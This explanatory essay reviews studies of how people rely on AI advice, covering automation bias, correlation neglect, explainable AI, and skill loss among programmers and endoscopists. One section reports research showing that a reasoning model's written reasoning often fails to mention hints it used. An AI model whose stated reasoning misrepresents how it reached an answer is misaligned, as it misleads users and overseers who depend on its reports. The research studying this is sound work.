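Trusting an AI system can be sensible even if it leads to some over-reliance, because the system may prevent more mistakes than it causes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with help from AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, meaning that clinicians followed the AI when it was wrong. In 1,000 readings, that works out to about 128 mistakes without the AI and 36 with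 it, up to 18 of them due to automation bias.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Over-reliance is hard to study with good advice, because following it is usually the right thing to do. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore looked for questions that an AI model would get wrong. They chose small visual details in films that people rarely write about online, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the six questions wrong.

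The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. In the first, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three wrong answers they had saved for each question. This time people without AI declined 44%, and people with AI access declined 3%.

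Access to AI also made people less accurate. In the conditions where the researchers measured accuracy and no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge would not have lowered their scores, so some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong one. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

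In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. It then makes sense to answer only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers reminded people of these payments at every question in the third of their main studies, with these results:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
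| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% |

People with AI asked for its advice less often when money was at stake, an average of 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. They also got more answers right, as the checking rule would predict when mistakes cost more. But they still answered far too often. Judging by the averages, they lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. Payments made people somewhat more cautious with or without AI.

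In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. Without payments, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no advice. Deciding to ask for help therefore does not cause the effect.

The researchers deliberately picked questions the AI would fail, so the accuracy figures don't estimate how much harm AI does in ordinary use. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Participants using one of those models might have gained from following it. The stakes were also small, and the paper had not gone through peer review when IBM Think interviewed Capraro about it.

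The objection weakens the finding about behaviour much less. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions this way, just as an accountant doesn't know which invoice her assistant will get wrong. Their responses to wrong answers are therefore a fair sample of how people respond when a system fails without warning. However, the experiments don't show that a reliable system causes over-trust, because Marcoccia and colleagues never varied how reliable the AI was. They also don't show whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer already in front of them, or stopped thinking because it sounded fluent. A better test would give one group an assistant with an excellent record and another group one with a mediocre record, then have both assistants make the same mistake.

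### Cognitive surrender

Research at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania comes closer, because its AI was sometimes right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people, based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

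Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, who discuss this work, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, or adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation.

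They also propose a theory to explain it. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning done outside the brain, by an AI. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their claim that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the behaviour than for the theory. Someone who expects an AI to solve almost every short puzzle, and finds it tiring to work them out herself, would follow it for the reasons in the checking rule, and would look exactly like someone who had surrendered her judgement. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how often each person expected the AI to be wrong. The higher confidence after wrong advice is better evidence for the theory, since someone who was only saving effort should still realise that she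 hadn't checked.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also over-trust a system because its answer matches their own. Suppose the accountant thinks an invoice is equally likely to be genuine or fake, then notices an odd address that is three times as common on fakes. The odds that the invoice is fake are now 3 to 1, or 75%. The assistant also gives 75%, based only on the same address. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90% sure without any new evidence.

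This can change her decision. Suppose she also sees that the bank account matches earlier payments, which is four times as common on genuine invoices as on fake ones. The correct odds of a fake are then 3 to 4, or 43%, so she should accept the invoice. If she counts the address twice, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%, and she rejects it.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes a formal model of it, in which the mistake costs nothing if the person and the AI have no evidence in common. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop a model for yes-or-no decisions. Each side adds up its clues into a score, written ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI, which is positive if the clues favour "yes". The worker then decides by the sign of

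w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

where w_H and w_A are the weights she gives to each. If she and the AI have the same number of clues and share a fraction λ of them, both weights should be 1/(1 + λ). A worker who ignores the overlap uses a weight of 1 for her own score, and for the AI's score a weight β that expresses how much she trusts it.

Whether such a worker gains from the AI depends on how many clues it has and what share of them she already has. Suppose she already has nine-tenths of its clues and trusts it fully (β = 1). The AI then improves her accuracy only if it has more than 80% as many clues as she does. A weaker AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone, because its few new clues don't make up for the double counting. If she gives it half the weight, the threshold falls to 60%. A worker who double counts can therefore benefit from trusting the AI less than its accuracy would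 justify.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who assumes her wrong diagnosis is correct because the AI agrees with it.

The model shows how double counting could do harm, but Kong and colleagues found under-trust in the data they analysed. They used ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The sample contains 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Seeing the AI's answers raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. There was little overlap to double-count, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, and the results ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely.

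This made them somewhat less accurate with the stronger model. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and people who used it were right 85.1% of the time. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they went with GPT-4o in 70% of cases. A simulated rule that weighed their confidence against GPT-4o's accuracy went with GPT-4o in about 92% of those cases and was right 87.7% of the time overall. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the people, who could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

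The rule used each model's success rate over as many as 50 attempts at the same question. Nobody in the study had that information, so people who gave GPT-4o less weight may have been reasonably cautious. Both models are also from 2024, and people may give newer ones more weight.

### Evidence that people reject good advice

ChatBench is one of several studies in which people relied on AI too little. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used a program trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The radiologists gave its results too little weight, almost entirely because they treated it as less accurate than it was. People in a fact-checking experiment also used AI too little, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

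Under-use of automation is not new either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless a manager was present. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the work. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research had often found people under-using automated aids as well as relying on them too much.

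These results rule out the claim that people always come to trust a reliable system too much. They are consistent with the narrower claim that people often can't judge the system case by case and so rely on a general impression of it. They may then accept a wrong answer in one case and reject a right one in another. The people who followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements probably made both mistakes, even though they trusted it too little on average.

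What people know about the task may decide which mistake is more common. In the film experiments, many people had no answer of their own, so they might accept almost any suggestion. A radiologist has her own reading of the X-ray, based on years of training. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it fits an older finding, which Marcoccia and colleagues mention, that people who already hold an opinion usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. The accountant may therefore argue with the assistant about van repairs, even when it is right, and accept whatever it tells her about Polish tax law.

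## Whether explanations and interactive interfaces lead to learning

People might judge an AI system's answers better if it showed the reasons for each one. A radiologist who sees that a program based its diagnosis on a shadow in the lung can examine the shadow herself, and after many such cases she may learn which diagnoses to trust. If she can also mark a reason as wrong, the program may learn to stop using it.

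This hope motivates much of explainable AI, or XAI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces its rise as a formal field to 2016, when the US military research agency DARPA began funding methods that explain a model's decisions after the fact. Most of the experiments below measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, which can happen without anyone learning anything.

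### What an explanation shows

A feature-importance explanation shows which parts of the input most affected a model's answer. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a beer review, and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results and highlights the words with the largest weights. If a model classifies "ugly bottle, superb beer" as a positive review, LIME will probably highlight "superb".

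An example-based explanation shows earlier cases that resemble the new one or that strongly influenced the model. For an X-ray, it might show three training images that the model treats as similar, with their diagnoses. The radiologist can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.

Neither kind of explanation shows whether the answer is right. The reviewer may have meant "superb" sarcastically, and the three X-rays may look similar only because they came from the same scanner. An explanation can also tell an expert what she already knows. In an example from Afroogh and colleagues, a highlight on a mammogram marks a lesion the radiologist has already found, but she needs help deciding whether to take a biopsy.

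### Whether explanations improve decisions

In many early studies, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone, which suggested that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI alone did better in these studies than the people it was helping. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understood its reasons.

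To remove this shortcut, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. For the beer reviews, the results were:

| Who judged the reviews | Share right |
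|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the words that mattered most | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The other two tasks gave the same result. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations that a researcher had selected by hand were no better.

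The highlights may have had little to add to the AI's confidence score, which already gave people a good indication of where to be careful. The AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, and seven were among the 25 on which it was less confident.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues thought that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

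The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them is tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the checking rule predicts. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

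These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. People can confirm the answer by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas highlighted words in a review don't prove that the AI's answer is right. Participants could also check each path without learning anything about the AI. The researchers spread its mistakes across short, medium and long paths so that nobody would notice a pattern. This made the experiments a cleaner test of checking, but left participants with little to learn about where the AI fails.

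### Explanations from language models

Language models give fluent explanations for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from an imaginary model called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

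Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. People also over-relied less when an explanation contradicted itself, but that finding comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so it may depend on those questions. Like the path through the maze, sources probably help because they let people check the answer against something other than the model's explanation.

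Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or calibration. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance rose at least as much when its predictions were wrong as when they were right. Persuasive explanations also made them slower.

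An explanation that gives both sides might work better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

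| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

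Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only weakly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so their judgement improved. With 25 people in each group and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides looks promising, but a much larger experiment would have to confirm that it helps.

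Participants' feeling of having understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In 83% of cases, they found that the argument for an answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

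### Whether a model's written reasons are its real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can mislead people about the system even if it is clear. One way to test faithfulness is to change the model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text.

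Another test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2%. Someone who reads its reasoning on a puzzle with a helpful hint might form a worse mental model of it, thinking it solved the puzzle unaided and expecting it to solve similar puzzles without a hint.

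The same paper cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason in writing were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but it used only hints that invite the model to agree with the user. R1 also dates from early 2025, so neither result shows how faithful the newest models are.

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check a single answer. If a student can follow each step of a derivation, the derivation supports the answer regardless of how the model found it. Learning where a model fails is harder because it requires information about the model itself. This is even more difficult with commercial systems. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text.

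### Teaching a model by correcting its reasons

In interactive machine learning, a person corrects a model in short cycles and quickly sees the effect. For example, someone using Teachable Machine might notice that it mistakes a mug for a bowl, add more pictures of mugs, and try again. But the user corrects only the model's answers, so if she photographed all her mugs on the kitchen table, the model may learn to recognise the table instead.

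Explanatory debugging also lets the user correct the reasons behind a prediction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) describes a program that sorted messages by topic and showed how strongly each word counted towards each topic. Users could add words, remove them or change their importance, and the program updated its predictions. Compared with people using an ordinary learning system, these users understood the program 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

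This is one of the few experiments in which an explanation clearly helped both the person and the machine. It worked partly because the classifier was simple. The explanation was faithful because it showed the word weights the classifier used, and correcting those weights directly changed the cause of a mistake. A modern neural network has too many weights for anyone to adjust by hand. The learning was still asymmetric, since users learned about the program but not how to sort messages better.

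Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a method for more complex models:

1. The model selects a case from which it expects to learn a lot, and shows its answer with a LIME explanation.
2. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong, and marks any highlighted feature that should not matter.
3. The program makes copies of the case with the marked feature changed and the correct answer kept.
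4. The model trains on the original and the copies, then selects another case.

If a classifier identifies mugs by the table they sit on, the copies would show the same mugs on other surfaces, so the table would no longer help it find the right answer.

Developers can also build the correction into the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). In a slightly simplified form, training minimises the average over all images of

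ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ × Σ_d A_d × (∂f(x)/∂x_d)²

Here f(x) is the model's score for image x, y is the correct diagnosis, and ℓ is the loss. A_d is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The term ∂f(x)/∂x_d measures how much the score changes when that feature changes slightly, so the penalty grows when the model relies on a feature the person has marked. The size of the penalty also depends on λ.

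### A hospital's label on an X-ray

Suppose a classifier learns to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of 100 patients at each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats many serious cases, so 80 of its patients have pneumonia, and it prints a label in the corner of every X-ray. Hospital B prints no label, and 10 of its patients have pneumonia. In a similar real case, Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a pneumonia classifier could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

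To keep the arithmetic simple, let the classifier use only two features: whether the lungs show signs of pneumonia, and whether the image has a label. The signs appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A radiologist sees the highlight on the label and marks it as irrelevant in all 200 images. With λ = 1, the best classifier that uses the label freely compares with the best one that ignores it as follows:

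| | Uses the label | Ignores the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signs in the lungs | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Weight on the label | 3.58 | 0 |
| Average loss | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Penalty | 3.58² = 12.8 | 0 |
| Loss plus penalty | 13.1 | 0.41 |
| Right at hospitals A and B | 86% | 85.5% |
| Right at a third hospital | 50% | 85% |

Relying on the label reduces the loss, so training favours it when there is no penalty. The penalty adds far more to the loss than the label removes, so training moves the label's weight close to zero.

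The third hospital prints no label, and half its patients have pneumonia. The classifier that relies on the label treats its absence as strong evidence of health and misses every case of pneumonia, while the other classifier finds 80% of them. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate at the two original hospitals, so testing them there would give little warning of this failure. The explanation showed that the classifier was brittle before it was used at a new hospital.

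The correction also has limits. If the radiologist marked the label on only one of the 200 images, the average penalty would be 0.06, and relying on the label would still give a lower total loss than ignoring it. A real classifier might also recognise hospital A by the brightness of its images or the position of its patients, which nobody has marked. Afroogh and colleagues warn that a highlight may fall on part of an image while the model responds to an artefact that the explanation method can't detect. Removing the label also discards useful information at hospitals A and B, where it helps predict pneumonia. Whether to mark the label as irrelevant therefore depends on where doctors will use the classifier.

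### Where the exchange breaks down

Users often can't respond to an explanation. If a program highlights the label but has no button for marking it as irrelevant, the radiologist may learn something but can't teach the program anything. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, in which interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding but was the least used approach. *Editable XAI* (2026) proposes explanations that both the person and the AI can edit.

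Users can easily correct a chatbot, but the correction may disappear when the conversation ends. It may also change only the chatbot's explanation. If a chatbot chose its answer because of a hint and a user corrects a step in its derivation, it may produce a better derivation of the same answer. Even the X-ray correction could disappear if the developer later retrains the classifier on new images without the radiologist's marks.

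Much less is known about whether the person learns. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) notes that people explain things mainly to help each other learn, but that research on AI explanations rarely mentions learning as a goal. Palod and colleagues' experiment used eight exam problems, which gave people little chance to learn where the model fails. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after each of 50 reviews, which should make learning easier, but an average over all the reviews doesn't show whether people improved.

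A better experiment would give one group the AI's answers with explanations and another group only the answers, and give both groups the same feedback. It would then remove the explanations and ask both groups to predict which new cases the AI will get wrong. It should also have them do some cases without the AI, to test their own skill at the task.

### The case for moving beyond explanations

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers, think the field should stop trying to win the trust of users, such as doctors or customers, by explaining a complex model's outputs after the fact. Their criticism does not apply to models simple enough to understand directly, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

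Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation that accurately describes a model's calculations is too complex for users to understand. An explanation simple enough to understand leaves out or misrepresents what the model does, so users wrongly believe that they understand it. They cite an experiment with 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias, though this figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy.

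They add a logical argument about methods such as LIME, which use a simple model to explain a complex one. If the simple model matches the complex one completely, the complex one was never opaque. If it doesn't, users need a third model to explain how the two differ, then a fourth, and so on. This standard is too high for an explanation. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can test it by using it to find their way. Similarly, researchers don't need a third model to test how often the simple model predicts the complex one's answers.

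Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify what AI systems produce, using agreed tests, certificates and records of accuracy, instead of giving users explanations. Patients already benefit from acetaminophen, a common painkiller that clinical tests have shown to work, although scientists don't fully understand how. Experts and AI systems would also learn from each other through continuous feedback, while other people would rely on the experts' verdict.

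Verification is sound advice where experts can check the results, and it fits the evidence from mazes and sources better than persuasive explanations do. But it can miss a system that gives right answers for bad reasons. If certification relied on tests at hospitals A and B, the classifier that uses the label would do slightly better. A test at the third hospital would reveal the problem, but the examiners would have to think of running it and would still need to find the cause. The highlight on the label, though incomplete, shows them what to investigate and correct.

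The distinction between developers, who may use explanations, and users, who supposedly shouldn't, also becomes unclear when users teach the system. The radiologist who marks the label, for example, is a user doing a developer's job. If experts and AI systems are to learn from each other, as Afroogh and colleagues hope, the experts need to see some of what the system relies on.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), writing before Afroogh and colleagues, make a broader case for explanations in *Explainable AI*. AI now outperforms people at several scientific and engineering tasks, and they argue that explanations combined with causal reasoning can let people learn from what these models have found. For example, an engineer might discover which part of an airflow a model relies on to predict drag, then change that part in an experiment to test whether it causes the drag.

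This argument identifies when explanations seem most useful, though it does not test what scientists learn. The engineer treats the explanation as a hypothesis, and has the time, knowledge and equipment to test it. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses. A doctor with ten minutes per patient can rarely run an experiment, so she may treat the same explanation as a reason to believe the answer. Having experts verify the system may well be safer for her, provided they can still recognise a wrong diagnosis without its help.

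## Whether people gain or lose skill by working with AI

Experts can check an AI system's diagnoses only if they can still make diagnoses themselves. Working with the system could strengthen that skill or weaken it, and studies of the question often measure different things. Suppose an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera, uses a program that draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. She could improve in three ways:

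- She finds more polyps while the program is on.
- She finds more polyps than she used to when the program is off.
- She gets better at noticing when the program has missed a polyp or marked healthy tissue.

A doctor who uses an AI program to look for polyps can improve in three ways. She can find more polyps with the program's help, find more without it, or get better at noticing the program's mistakes. The first requires no learning and disappears when the program is off. The second means she has become more skilled. The third protects her from over-trust, and it depends partly on the second, because she can't notice that the program missed a polyp unless she can find it herself. She can also improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another, so a study in which doctors find more polyps with AI doesn't show that they have learned anything.

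### Learning from a machine's discoveries

Some of the best evidence that people can keep what they learn from a machine comes from *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,155 paid participants played a game, collecting points by making ten moves through a network. Players could earn up to about 2,000 points by always taking the best immediate reward, or up to 2,650 by accepting three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each. Because people tend to avoid losses, the researchers expected few to find the better strategy, but a small neural network learned it in about five minutes of training.

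The researchers randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were trained programs. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They watched that player solve a network, copied the moves, tried the same network themselves and received feedback. After four rounds, they solved four new networks on their own.

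One of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned the strategy. It survived in nine of them to the last generation, whose members had never seen a program play. People in the first generation after the programs scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in all-human populations. Three generations later the advantage was 229 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 407.

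This is a gain of the second kind, because people used the strategy on new networks without help. Many also understood it, since about 30% to 50% of players in each generation described it in writing. But people in the all-human populations almost never had a good strategy to copy, so the experiment shows that a machine can supply an idea people lack, but not that it teaches the idea better than a person who already has it.

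The researchers also had to choose the task carefully. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without a machine, and they couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when players copied someone at random instead of the best performer. A machine's discovery is likely to spread only if people wouldn't easily find it, can learn it and can see that it works.

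Go and chess seem to meet these conditions. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research that found people played Go significantly better after AlphaGo, and other research that found subtler changes in opening moves. This evidence is observational, so players may have improved partly for other reasons. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game. They showed positions illustrating these concepts to four grandmasters who were already among the best players in the world, and all four got better at solving such positions. But four players are too few to estimate a typical gain, and they may have improved partly because solving similar positions is good practice in itself.

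### Programmers who learn with AI

Most people use AI to get work done rather than to study its discoveries. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on what programmers learn when they use AI this way. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python every week had to learn Trio, a library none of them knew. Some engineers had an AI assistant for the two coding tasks and others did not, and they all then took a quiz.

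The AI group learned less on average. Anthropic, where the researchers work, reports that this group scored an average of 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to find an AI's mistakes. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

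The AI group learned less of a new skill, at least as measured by a quiz right after the tasks. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the result doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Some of the AI group still did well. InfoQ reports that those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. The researchers didn't assign people to these styles, so the ones who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

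In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with unusual rules. Half of them, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code and then had to add new features to it.

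The students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately. But they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, even though the agent showed them every change and summarised what it had done. When both groups added features using only the chatbot, they did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent's users started with better code but knew less about how it worked, and these two effects cancelled out.

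That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in understanding. It relies on comparing students whose first websites were equally good, and a student who built a good website by hand probably differs from one whose agent built it. The agent's users also had only five minutes to get used to the chatbot, while the others had already worked with it on the first task.

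The agent also made differences in skill harder to see. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better websites. Among students who used the agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the quality of the website but still strongly predicted how well they understood it. So a teacher or employer who sees only the finished website can't tell who could repair it.

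How students used the agent may have mattered too. Those who used programming terms in their instructions answered 74% of the questions correctly, while those who copied the task description answered 65% correctly, although both groups had similar prior knowledge. Students who approved changes one file at a time scored 78%, and those who accepted changes automatically scored 62%. But the students who approved each file had known more from the start, and even they understood their code less well than the average student who used the chatbot.

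### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI detection program in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the program with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

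The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Although the centres chose at random which days would have AI, the study's main comparison is between two periods, so it is observational. The periods also differed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each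 examination. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with AI add to this doubt. In the second period, endoscopists using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors searched less carefully even with the program's help. The fall was also largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

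Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because these doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. It also seems unlikely that people with an average of almost 28 years' experience would forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors found less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Such a habit would harm patients just as much, but doctors could probably correct it faster than they could regain a lost skill.

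A Norwegian trial is consistent with a temporary effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had a detection program, while they used it, and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

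| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the program. After it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI, once adjusted for differences between patient groups such as age (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, they appeared to keep part of the gain, but their last group of patients was older, and older people have more polyps. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point.

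Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither upskilling nor deskilling, but this does not show that neither occurred. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary practice could have offset a loss caused by the program.

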